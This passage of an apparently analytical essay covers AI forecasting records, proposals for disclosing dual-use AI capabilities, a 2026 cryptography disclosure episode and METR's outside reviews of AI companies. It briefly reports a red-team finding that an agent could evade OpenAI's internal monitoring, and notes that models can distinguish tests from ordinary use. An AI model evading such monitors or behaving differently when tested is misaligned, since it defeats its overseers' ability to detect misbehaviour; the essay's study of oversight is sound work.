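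The two percentages work out at about four people against five, so the trial could have missed a modest benefit, and it tested models that are now more than a year old. But the forecasters had expected a large effect. They had underestimated how soon a model would reach certain test scores, yet they overestimated how much it would help a beginner. This gives companies a reason to publish both kinds of forecast, such as "the model will match expert virologists on this test" and "the model will double the number of novices who finish this protocol". A public health agency needs the second kind more.

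The Forecasting Research Institute has since turned such surveys into a regular series. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (LEAP, 2025) describes monthly surveys of computer scientists, economists, technologists, superforecasters and the public. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) had answers from 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. It asked for the probability that AI would solve or substantially assist in solving a Millennium Prize problem, which is an easier condition to meet than AI solving one alone. In June 2026, the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* returned for the first time to a question from the previous summer, about AI's impact on society by 2040, which made it possible to see how people had revised their views.

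Even professionals still have trouble wording forecast questions. The Forecasting Research Institute had to correct its first report on the panel after critics noticed that one question asked, in effect, for a prediction of how people would later judge AI progress. The institute had treated the answers as predictions about progress itself.

### The AI Futures Project's November forecast

The AI Futures Project, where Kokotajlo works, publicly grades its own forecasts. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress on measurable questions was about 65% as fast as in their scenario AI 2027. They later raised this figure to about 75%. Kokotajlo also forecasts when there will be an AI that a company would rather keep than its human software engineers. In April, the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved his median date from late 2029 to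 mid-2028. The forecasts in August's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* were only slightly earlier.

A much larger change came on November 10, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They mean roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had previously given this a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The group also gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

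METR's assessment of Anthropic was the biggest single reason for the change. The company had accelerated to about twice its historical pace, and METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues convert this into a 1.7-times speed-up due to AI. Even the most aggressive version of the model they had published less than three months earlier gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

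When something the model gave a 4% chance happens, either the model or the measurement is wrong. Lifland and colleagues mostly conclude that the model was wrong, and they list possible repairs without choosing one. But METR would not have been surprised by any total speed-up from 1.3 to 3 times, and a figure at the low end would have been much closer to what the old model predicted. Lifland and colleagues' other methods give arrival dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. The earliest comes from the old model, restricted to runs that match METR's figure, and the latest from extending the trend in how productive staff say AI makes them. In the same post, they call for an urgent pause in frontier development, so they want the forecast to lead to action. That gives them a motive to publish quickly, though their record of grading their own forecasts counts in their favor.

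### Weighing forecasters who disagree

Suppose a company gives an event an 80% chance, an expert panel 50% and a group of superforecasters 20%. A reader who knows nothing about their records should take the average, 50%. If the event happens, the three forecasts have Brier scores of 0.04, 0.25 and 0.64, where lower is better. Those scores average 0.31, while the averaged forecast scores 0.25. Because the Brier score squares each error, the average forecast can never score worse than the forecasters do on average.

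Nearly all forecasters have expected progress on AI benchmarks to be slower than it was, and averaging their forecasts does not remove an error they share. For a question about a test score in the next year, it therefore makes sense to move toward the forecasters who expect faster progress. The laboratory trial suggests that the case for doing so is much weaker for questions about AI's effects on the world. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) finds a similar split in Kokotajlo's record, where the technical predictions in an early scenario about 2026 mostly held up but the political and cultural ones mostly did not.

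Readers can also learn from how forecasters change their minds. In 2025, a Redwood Research post, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, lowered its author's probability of fully automated AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25% to about 15%. The group's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* moved the other way after several models in a row beat expectations. Someone who revises in both directions is at least responding to evidence, but a forecaster whose dates keep moving the same way should ask why the last few revisions were too small. Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* frankly acknowledges that its author's mid-January forecasts for 2026 were much too conservative on software engineering, about a month after they were made.

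When two groups disagree, it is most useful to ask what result would lead them to agree. In METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), experts and superforecasters estimated the chance that AI development would become three times as fast. If tests showed AI doing better than human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects, their medians would rise to similar levels, 20.5% and 18%. They would learn little from AI beating people on day-long research tasks, because many already expected that by 2027. A developer that wants to settle arguments should therefore publish its results on month-long projects first.

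It is harder to say whether inside information makes outsiders more accurate. METR's access to Anthropic clearly changed the AI Futures Project's forecast, but nobody will know until at least the end of 2027 whether the change made it more accurate. Company leaders' good record could be due to inside knowledge, but a simpler explanation is that they are always bullish and bullish forecasts have done well over the last 18 months.

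Parry and colleagues found that forecasts of outbreak risk became much more similar after participants had seen the trial's results and one another's answers, but people can agree and still be wrong. A developer could test whether its unpublished results make forecasts more accurate by giving the results to a random half of a forecasting panel, asking both halves the same 30 questions about the next six months, and comparing their Brier scores.

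## Who is told what, and what stays secret

When a developer publishes a capability report, its rivals and people who want to misuse the model can read it too. Most proposals therefore call for giving the full report to a few recipients and a shorter version, or nothing, to everyone else.

### What each recipient can do

Governments have the most options. O'Brien, Ee and colleagues interviewed 66 experts and listed many possible responses in *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024). If a model turns out to be good at hacking, a government can check whether the electricity grid's computers need better protection, order tests of similar models, and press the developer to guard the model against theft. It can also warn its allies and use its intelligence services to find out whether a hostile state has the same ability. If the danger is biological, it can ask companies that make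 DNA to order to improve their screening.

Other developers can test their own models for the same ability and restrict access if they find it. Companies that rent out computing power can protect stored model weights or refuse to host a dangerous model. Cybersecurity firms can use the model to find and fix flaws before attackers exploit them. Outside researchers have less power to act, but they can notice when a developer has misread its own results.

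Voters can ask for laws even though they can't secure a power grid themselves, and some defenses need almost everyone to take part. Too many hospitals, banks and town councils need to replace their encryption for a government to brief them all quietly, the way it can brief ten companies about a flaw in their software.

O'Brien and colleagues argue that early warning helps only if attackers don't yet know that the ability exists or can't get a model that has it. Each additional recipient of the warning makes a leak to attackers more likely. Attackers can get such a model if somebody steals or publishes the weights, or if another developer catches up.

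### A coordinator between finders and defenders

O'Brien and colleagues base their five-step system on how security researchers handle software flaws. The finder tells the software's maker in private, and the public hears about the flaw later, ideally after the maker has fixed it. Their version covers "dual-use" capabilities, such as helping non-experts make biological weapons, automating cyberattacks or evading human control.

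1. A finder, who may work for the developer or independently, gets evidence that a model has such a capability. The finder reports it to the developer and to a coordinator, either because the law requires it or voluntarily and with legal protection.
2. The coordinator, ideally a government office chosen by Congress, sorts the reports by how serious they are.
3. The coordinator passes each important report to the agency responsible for that kind of danger. For the most serious ones it also sets up a working group.
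4. These agencies and the companies they work with investigate the capability and prepare defenses.
5. The public learns of the capability only after the defenders have had as much time as possible.

In one of the two worked examples, a developer finds before release that its model is good at hacking, and the government and AI developers then use the model to protect critical infrastructure. Anthropic did something similar when it gave Claude Mythos Preview to organizations that maintain important software. But it told the public on the same day, whereas a coordinator would have alerted the defenders earlier and the public later.

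The system depends on a clear definition of a dual-use capability, and many of the experts independently complained that existing definitions are too vague. A company that is unsure what counts might report everything to avoid liability, which would flood the coordinator, or it might report too little for fear that the legal protection does not cover borderline cases. In 2024, no agency was clearly responsible for dangers such as deception by AI models, so the coordinator might have had nobody to send such a report to.

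The private stage might also never end, because defenders can nearly always use more time. People who find software flaws often set a deadline after which they will publish the flaw, whether or not the maker has fixed it. A coordinator would need to set a similar deadline and publicly explain each extension.

The coordinator mostly waits for someone to find something alarming. Mulani and Whittlestone's *Proposing a Foundation Model Information-Sharing Regime for the UK*, published by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) in 2023, instead describes a voluntary pilot in which developers would report routinely on any new model that used a great deal of computing power or had especially general abilities. The pilot was meant to help the government avoid another hasty reaction like the one after ChatGPT's launch. Developers would submit a "training run report" at least a month before training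 and another at least a month before release, with updates in between. Each report would list every evaluation the developer had run, the results, and the number, type and location of the chips.

These reports would go to one government office, where a policy manager and two technical experts would turn them into advice for regulators, standards bodies and national security advisers. Outside organizations could comment on the advice, but only a few trusted officials would see the unredacted reports. A team of three was a sensible size for a pilot in 2023, but it could hardly keep up with how often developers now update their models.

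The UK pilot would be better at showing trends, including beneficial ones, while the coordinator would be better in an emergency. A government could run both, but neither is designed mainly to inform the public. Kolt and colleagues' *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) proposes that developers report safety-critical information to other companies and civil society as well as to government.

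### Opening the research itself

The AI Futures Project would remove most of these distinctions between recipients. Its Plan A proposes a US-Chinese agreement with "total research transparency", under which each country could see the other's research, object to anything it did not like, and perhaps negotiate a ban.

Ajeya Cotra of METR assesses the idea in *Total research transparency would be nice*. As she describes it, outsiders could read the companies' research and run any experiment that the companies' researchers can run, including ones that train a model further. The weights would stay hidden even from the companies' researchers.

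Cotra thinks this would make good rules far easier to work out and enforce. She had just led METR's work on its *Frontier Risk Report*. METR had to justify every request in advance, which limited what it could ask. It could ask whether models reasoned in a form people cannot read, and all four companies said theirs did not. But it could not simply ask them to describe their training in detail. Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers, and for months only a small group at METR could discuss them. When other researchers saw the material, they raised many points the group had not considered.

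This is useful first-hand evidence that a small group of readers misses things, though it comes from one project and from someone whose work would be easier if companies were more open. Cotra also expects openness to help with enforcement, because researchers at rival companies can spot a violation and have a motive to report it. Openness would also make it harder for a company to train a model to be secretly loyal to its owners.

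Cotra concedes that total transparency would require governments to force some of the world's most powerful companies to give up enormously valuable intellectual property, and that the United States would lose much of its lead over China. She expects to have to settle for a more limited system based on outside auditors. Without an international agreement, the published methods would also help any well-funded group build a dangerous model of its own. Total transparency therefore only makes sense as part of a deal that controls who can use those methods.

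### The cryptography findings of 2026

In December 2026 it emerged that AI companies had for months been telling the US government, but not the public, about an alarming ability in cryptography, the mathematics that protects messages, payments and passwords. They mainly told the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and also protects the US government's most sensitive networks.

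VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that they were making much faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. The companies had not broken encryption, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. These private conversations had been going on since the summer.

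The public heard about the findings on December 2, when the NSA and two other federal offices announced that American companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some of the cryptography in current use. They said in a joint statement that the discoveries did not present "an immediate and widespread threat". On the same day, the NSA told operators of sensitive government systems to switch immediately to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. In that advisory, quoted at length in Tsai's *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (2026), the NSA called the discoveries and quantum computing together "a significant threat". The two messages are compatible, since a threat can be serious without being immediate, but few readers would have known which one to act on.

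On December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI gave a fuller account in a joint statement. While testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in the underlying mathematics. The weaknesses did not affect the US government's post-quantum standards and posed no immediate threat to the public. The companies had reported them promptly and consulted the government closely about what to disclose and when. They did not name the affected methods, explain how they had found the weaknesses or give the exact dates.

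Some companies learned more than the public did. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, wrote that he had been briefed but could not share all the details. He advised people to assume the problem affected anything using RSA or elliptic curves, two families of methods that protect much of the internet. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that the NSA's guidance also told operators to remove several encryption methods, some of which websites commonly use.

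Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, reports that neither the companies nor the government had said whether the findings only weakened some mathematical assumptions or completely broke the cryptographic methods. Without this information, people online claimed that RSA no longer worked and that banks had only days or weeks left. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*, describe a week of conflicting warnings that unsettled markets.

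Anthropic's other research made the confusion worse. On November 30 it had published papers on possible weaknesses in lattice cryptography, a basis for some post-quantum methods. Those results were unrelated to the secret ones and much less urgent. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser said the published attack would need a quantum computer of astronomical power to threaten current systems. But a reader who knew only that AI had found flaws in encryption could easily have confused the two discoveries, and might have decided not to adopt the methods the government was recommending.

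Outsiders could not have worked out the truth themselves. On November 28, the mathematician John D. Cook discussed rumors that AI companies were keeping dangerous results secret, and gave a reason to suspect the rumors were false (*Cryptography in the Age of AI*, 2026). Four days later, the government confirmed that companies had reported such results.

A better first announcement would have included a rough measure of severity, such as whether an attack was already practical for anyone or might become so within a year. This would have revealed little about the mathematics to attackers. Naming the affected methods is a harder decision because it would show attackers where to look, although Prince's advice and the NSA's guidance had already given them a good idea.

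It is still unclear what the NSA asked the companies to do. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) summarizes a New York Times story based on unnamed sources, which said the agency asked both companies to stop their cryptography research and limit any further work to a small team that coordinated closely with the NSA. VandeHei also reports a request to pause, and adds that some intelligence officials feared China could steal the work. He could not establish whether all the companies had complied. Anthropic and OpenAI did not mention a pause in their statement. On December 8, the NSA disputed the reports and denied that it was slowing AI, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026).

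VandeHei approves of how the government and the companies handled the findings, but compares the NSA's wider role to "a secret regulatory regime". He reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several unreleased models without saying so publicly. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) reports that in August the agency's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said the NSA wanted access to all models but did not say which companies were taking part in the government's voluntary testing program. An executive order lets the NSA's director decide when to share the results of classified tests with developers and researchers. The *CAISI Letter* (2026) from Senator Budd's office argues that open findings benefit later research.

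If only the government receives a report, it can act on the information without explaining itself. The rejected models may have been dangerous, but outsiders can't check. In Ball and Kokotajlo's worst case, only the companies and some senior officials knew what AI could do. That was roughly the situation in cryptography for several months. However, the NSA issued its public warning sooner than even the companies expected, although it could have kept the weaknesses secret and used them to read foreign messages.

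### Helping rivals

One objection to disclosure is that competitors gain from merely knowing that something is possible. Research is expensive partly because most ideas fail, and competitors who read a capability report learn that at least one approach has worked. They would learn this even if the report left out the method, as Ball and Kokotajlo proposed.

The usual reply is that rivals are close behind and will soon find out anyway. The cryptography case is some evidence for this. Anthropic and OpenAI found cryptographic weaknesses separately, within a few months of each other, so secrecy between them would have protected very little. But both are among the world's most advanced developers, and a weaker one might learn much more from the news. VandeHei reported, for example, that the companies might break encryption with enough computing power, so any government that reads the report now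 knows that the project may be worth paying for.

### Helping attackers

Attackers can also use the news, either to look for the same weakness or to decide which model to steal. Supporters of disclosure reply that defenders should hear first, and that attackers still need a model with the ability. O'Brien and colleagues build their whole system around telling defenders first. This works best when a few organizations can fix the problem, as with a browser flaw. It works less well for encryption, because millions of organizations have to replace their methods and most will not start until someone warns them publicly.

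There is good evidence that waiting puts more data at risk. According to the NSA's advisory, adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to read once they are able to. Each month that a hospital waits to change its encryption adds to the records that somebody may read later. There is also some evidence that a warning changes plans. Anthropic and OpenAI are moving the replacement of their own encryption forward from several years away to the first half of 2027. But they already knew the details, so their haste is weak evidence of how an ordinary company will react to a vague public notice.

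It is much harder to tell whether the announcement helped attackers. Nobody has shown that it did, but a state working on an attack would hardly admit to being helped. The same is true of the test results Anthropic published for Mythos Preview.

### Exposing trade secrets

A test score shows that a model can do something but usually reveals little about how the company trained it. The figures on chips and computing power in the UK pilot and in Belfield's proposed notice are more sensitive. The trade-secret objection is therefore weak against a plain capability report but stronger against one meant to support forecasts. The objection is correct about Plan A, which requires companies to give up most of their secrets.

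Mulani and Whittlestone reply that a small government unit with strict security would be unlikely to leak. They would limit who sees the full reports and agree with companies on how officials may share each piece of information. Their claim about leaks is plausible, but they offer it as their judgment rather than a finding.

The cryptography case is a partial test of their claim. The companies and the government kept the matter secret for months, until rumors spread and people familiar with the discussions spoke to reporters. The existence of the findings, the names of the companies and the alleged request to pause came out, but apparently not the mathematics. A company might reasonably conclude that it can trust the government with a technical method for a while, but that the news that it has one probably won't stay private for long.

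### Discouraging tests

A company that must report what its tests find can avoid reporting by not running them. O'Brien and colleagues found several disincentives to reporting, and Mulani and Whittlestone recognize that their pilot might make developers reluctant to run tests that could reveal risks. They suggest that the government promise to limit how it uses the information, and perhaps protect companies from liability. Neither proposal includes evidence that such promises would be enough.

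If the reports of a requested pause are right, the cryptography case strengthens this objection. Two companies tested their models and promptly told the government about an important finding, and the government then asked them to stop the research. Another developer might decide it is safer not to test its models on cryptography at all. Anthropic and OpenAI do not seem to have drawn that conclusion. They still defend such tests as a way to learn what a model can do before release and to give defenders time to act.

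Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, supports care in disclosing discoveries and welcomes closer coordination between AI companies, security agencies and cryptographers. She opposes slowing down discovery itself, because people trust a cryptographic method only after many experts have tried and failed to break it. She also doubts that anyone can keep a mathematical discovery inside one country or a handful of companies, so a pause in American research might only let somebody else find a weakness first.

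Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but her argument does not depend on that. The long history of open attacks on cryptographic methods supports its first part, and the separate discoveries at Anthropic and OpenAI support its second. The argument applies less well to biology, because developers can replace a weak encryption method with an existing one, but finding a new way to make a virus more dangerous does not produce a vaccine.

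The UK pilot contains a more practical answer to the reluctance to test, although Mulani and Whittlestone do not present it as one. Each training run report would list every evaluation the developer had run, so the office could see when a test was missing. If a developer had stopped testing its models on cryptography, for example, the office could ask why.

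## How outsiders check a company's account

The UK pilot would have required a company to list every evaluation it had run, but such a list doesn't show whether the company ran the tests well or described the results fairly. Outsiders can check this by reading the company's report critically, testing its internal models themselves, or working inside the company with access to its data and staff. METR has done all three, so its work is the best evidence of what each kind of access adds and what an evaluator has to accept in return.

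### Reading a company's report

Anyone can look for gaps in a published report and compare its figures with other public evidence. For example, Anthropic disclosed that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as they did from 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), of METR, calculated from this that coding agents alone had more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers. Kwa assumed that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025, and others at METR disagree with the conclusion. If AI models write longer programs to do the same job, eight times as much code could mean a much smaller gain, and outsiders can't tell from the published figure whether this is happening.

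METR's reviewers usually see more than the public. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared both redacted and unredacted drafts. But METR acknowledged that its methods at the time would not have withstood a developer that tried to game the review. A reviewer who works from documents the company has chosen can find weak arguments fairly easily, but false or missing figures are much harder to find.

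METR found several weak arguments in Anthropic's next report. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. The model had reached the top of most of the company's tests for this ability, so Anthropic relied mainly on an internal survey of 16 staff. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. Anthropic reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold.

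METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) lists several reasons to give the survey little weight:

- The lowest answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Someone who thought the chance was 1% and someone who thought it was 49% had to give the same answer.
- Five of the 16 first gave a higher answer. Anthropic then sent direct messages to those five, but not to the others, to clarify what they had meant. People may find it harder to give an alarming answer in a conversation than in a survey.
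- One of the five never answered the question directly. Anthropic counted this person as a no.
- The survey's title and opening lines told staff that Anthropic would use it to decide whether the model had reached a higher safety level, and a heading described the abilities in question as ones "we don't expect to see".

Because of its randomized trials with software developers, METR also doubted that people can judge AI's effect on their own work. Even a perfect survey would have left the argument incomplete, since it covered only full replacement. Progress could still become dangerously fast if AI ran all the experiments and people only chose the direction of research. Anthropic had also used AI research as an early indicator for automation in other fields without explaining why AI research would be automated first.

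METR still agreed that the risk was very low, largely because of its own tests of Opus 4.6 and because customers had used the model for months without any credible report that it had automated a dangerous field of science. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in the original report. An unreleased model has no such record of customer use, so a reviewer who finds the company's evidence inadequate has little else to rely on.

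The review led to a correction. METR expected Anthropic to change its account of the person who had not answered, and published both its original review and a version reflecting the change. METR recommended that future surveys use a larger sample and neutral wording, and let staff give any percentage. It also wanted Anthropic to report evidence that doesn't depend on opinions, such as how quickly its algorithms become more efficient.

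### Testing internal models

An evaluator who can test a model can judge it without asking the company's staff for their opinion. Four companies let METR test their best internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report* and read the models' raw chains of thought, the reasoning the models write out before they act. METR could therefore look for signs that a model was planning something it did not mention in its answer. The companies also gave METR private information about how they used and monitored AI and how fast they were progressing.

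Tests by outside evaluators can confirm that a model has an ability, but they are weaker evidence that it lacks one, particularly because models can now often distinguish tests from ordinary use. The evaluators must also trust the company to provide its best model. Tests of the model alone reveal little about how staff use it or whether the company's monitors would detect misbehavior.

METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies then chose which private facts METR could publish. They had no right to approve the public report as a whole, but they received a draft a week before publication, and METR made some small edits after they commented. Until a company had approved any of its private information for the report, it could withdraw without anyone announcing that it had taken part, so readers could learn nothing from a company's absence.

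METR itself decided which redactions were important enough to mention. It concedes that companies removed some interesting details that supported its main claims, and that the text does not mark these removals. It also tried to avoid inviting comparisons between the companies, so the report is of limited use for finding out which company's safeguards are weakest.

### Working inside a company

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who has nearly the same access as an employee and can examine the company as well as the model. Some proposed laws would require companies to accept one. METR published an example in October 2026, *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*. Two researchers, one from METR and one from Redwood Research, spent three weeks testing the system that monitors OpenAI's internal AI agents. They found several ways for an agent to evade it, and they learned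 that OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs when the testing began, which no test of the model's abilities would have revealed.

METR used inside access to measure the speed of research at Anthropic, and published its assessment on November 5, 2026. Anthropic had invited METR to review its data and interview its staff, according to Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). The work ran from August 12 to October 29 and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. Anthropic also showed METR metrics from the main stages of training and forecasts for a future model.

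*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave METR more access than METR had expected, although Anthropic could refuse individual requests. METR therefore learned much more about how Anthropic works than it had for the *Frontier Risk Report*. But it neither asked for nor received the unreleased models, so it relied on Anthropic's own scores for what the newest models could do.

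Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a figure close to 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The team based this estimate partly on AECI, Anthropic's index of benchmark scores, which METR found had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before.

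The 95% confidence interval for the AECI figure runs from 1.5 to 2.8, but it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include or how to build the index. When METR changed its assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, it got estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa reports that most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well. Anthropic had also progressed rather slowly before late 2025, which makes the later increase look larger.

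The estimate fell to 1.4 when models from all developers were included. METR gives two possible reasons for the difference. Anthropic's earlier figures may have understated what its models could do, in which case some of the apparent acceleration is a correction of that understatement. Or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks than Anthropic does, in which case their scores are a poor guide to Anthropic's real pace. There isn't enough public evidence to tell which explanation is right.

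A single jump with Claude Mythos Preview, followed by progress at the old rate, could explain the public models' scores. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the internal models don't fit this explanation. Adding their scores raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to about 1.9. The change is modest, but it makes a lasting increase in the rate of progress more likely.

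METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration. It thought causes other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, but guessed that by October 2026 AI was responsible for most of the increase, perhaps 80%. This is a guess partly because Anthropic's staff had no consensus on AI's share. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they tried far more of them. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

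In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) considers the central finding significant despite these limits, partly because METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. But much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, and a company can get twice as fast at those without getting twice as good at deciding what to research.

### Can staff measure their own speed-up?

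In informal polls on Anthropic's internal chat, staff used emoji reactions to estimate how much faster the best internal model made them at their work. The average for October was about 12 times. METR treated this as very loose evidence, just as it had treated the survey in February.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, checked the figure by working backward from METR's conclusion. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and had not seen the unredacted version. The calculation starts from the fact that models improve through both better methods and more computing power. If computing power grows at its usual rate, methods must more than double their pace for overall progress to double. The required speed-up is:

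m = 1 + 1/s

Here s is the share of ordinary progress that comes from better methods. If s is half, methods must improve three times as fast, and if s is two thirds, they must improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra allows for a range of two to three.

Finding better methods takes researchers' labor and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and computing power doesn't change, output grows with the square root of labor. A two- to threefold speed-up then needs four to nine times as much labor. Good ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra raises the estimate to perhaps ten times, close to the 12 that staff reported.

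The agreement is suggestive but not strong evidence, because small changes in the assumptions change the answer a lot. In the spring, staff had reported a fourfold gain, and Anthropic estimated that doubling the pace of progress would take about ten times that, or roughly a fortyfold gain. By that estimate, a twelvefold gain would be far too small to explain METR's finding. The index is a better guide to whether AI has doubled the pace of research than staff reports of how fast they feel.

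### What Anthropic removed

METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk. But under the terms of the assessment, Anthropic could remove any private information, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. According to METR, Anthropic removed it because other developers could use the details to speed up their own work.

Mowshowitz says the missing material includes METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks, and Cotra says it includes METR's reasons for thinking that AI caused most of the current acceleration. The public can therefore examine the AECI figures in some detail but must take the two most important judgments about the future largely on trust. METR did publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but warned that some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to keep secret.

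Anthropic's reason is plausible, because competitors could copy the methods that produced the gains if its training metrics revealed them. But the same reason would justify removing almost any good evidence from an assessment of why a company is getting faster, since competitors want to know the causes too.

METR found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations were very unsure how to combine it. This makes the redactions matter more, because others who saw the evidence could reach a different conclusion without finding any mistake in METR's work. METR acknowledged that readers must rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal." Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety framework, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and accepted that the redactions made the work harder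 to check.

A UK House of Commons committee asked for the full version on November 27. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on December 4. White broadly agreed with METR's conclusions and called the loss of outside verification a trade-off that the company continues to assess. The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), narrowed the request the same day, asking for a confidential copy by December 11. He accepted that there was a case for not publishing commercial secrets, but argued that this did not justify withholding them from a committee that could read them in private.

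Byrne is right to distinguish sharing evidence confidentially from publishing it. A confidential copy could leak, but it carries much less risk than publication. Members of parliament may not be the best people to interpret training metrics, but they could ask experts to read the evidence on the same terms. The public would have much better reason to believe METR's conclusions if a second group that had no part in the assessment reached them from the same material.

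### One report in two versions

In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2." METR later read the private version. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two, and the company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR also calculated from the private figures that the acceleration was 1.97 by one leading indicator, and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two."

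Anthropic's safety framework has a threshold at a twofold speedup. As Cotra describes it, a model reaches the threshold when the company observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to research, and the speedup is plausibly due to AI. The difference between 1.97 and 2.03 would not matter for most purposes, but here it decides whether a commitment takes effect.

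METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the catastrophic risk from its models as of July 15 was low. But METR thinks it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Cotra reads METR's assessment as evidence that Anthropic has now crossed it. In a filing for its stock market listing in early November, Anthropic said only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

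Anthropic can fairly defend the August sentence. Its best estimate was below two, and it expected any error to be an overestimate. METR's later estimate of about two includes data up to October, so it doesn't prove that the figure was two in July. It also covers total acceleration, including any part not caused by AI. If AI caused 80% of a doubling, its own contribution was a factor of about 1.8. METR compared recent progress with the average from March 2024 to October 2025, while the threshold uses the fastest sustained rate. If Anthropic sustained a faster rate for part of that period, the ratio for the threshold would be lower than METR's.

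The public sentence was still misleading. If a figure is equally likely to fall on either side of 1.97, the chance that it is at least two is a little under half. Anthropic's belief that the estimate was probably too high lowers that chance, but the company's private wording shows that it was not low enough to leave out. A software maintainer who read the public version would have concluded that the threshold was still some way off. Anthropic could have published its central estimate and its doubts in one more sentence, without revealing anything about its methods.

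Only someone with the private report could have found this. A critical reader of the public version might have asked for a number, but could not have known that Anthropic had written a less certain sentence elsewhere. METR published its finding in November, more than three months after the date the models' assessment refers to, and Anthropic had newer models by then.

### METR's independence

METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from the companies it assesses, but it depends on them in other ways. It discloses on its home page that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have given it access and free tokens, the units in which companies charge for AI use. It uses the tokens for evaluations, research and engineering, and during the Anthropic assessment it used them mostly to analyze data.

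Evaluators' dependence on a company for access is probably more serious than their dependence on it for free tokens. An evaluator that loses its free tokens can buy more, but only Anthropic can give it access to Anthropic's internal models. A reader of the *Frontier Risk Report* commented, "The evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation."

METR stands by its conclusions but acknowledges that its need for good relationships with companies influenced the design of the pilot, including the option to leave silently, and made it less willing to contest redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. Each omission is reasonable on its own, but many together would tend to make a company look better.

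The terms have changed from one piece of work to the next:

| METR's work | What METR could examine | What the company could do before publication |
|---|---|---|
| Review of Anthropic's February 2026 report | The public report and private supporting documents | Redact passages or veto the whole review; Anthropic did neither |
| *Frontier Risk Report* | Internal models with their raw reasoning, and private information about their use | Redact its own information or leave silently, but not block the report |
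| November 2026 assessment of Anthropic | Internal data, private reports and about 15 staff, but not the unreleased models | Redact private information, with METR free to disclose that it had |

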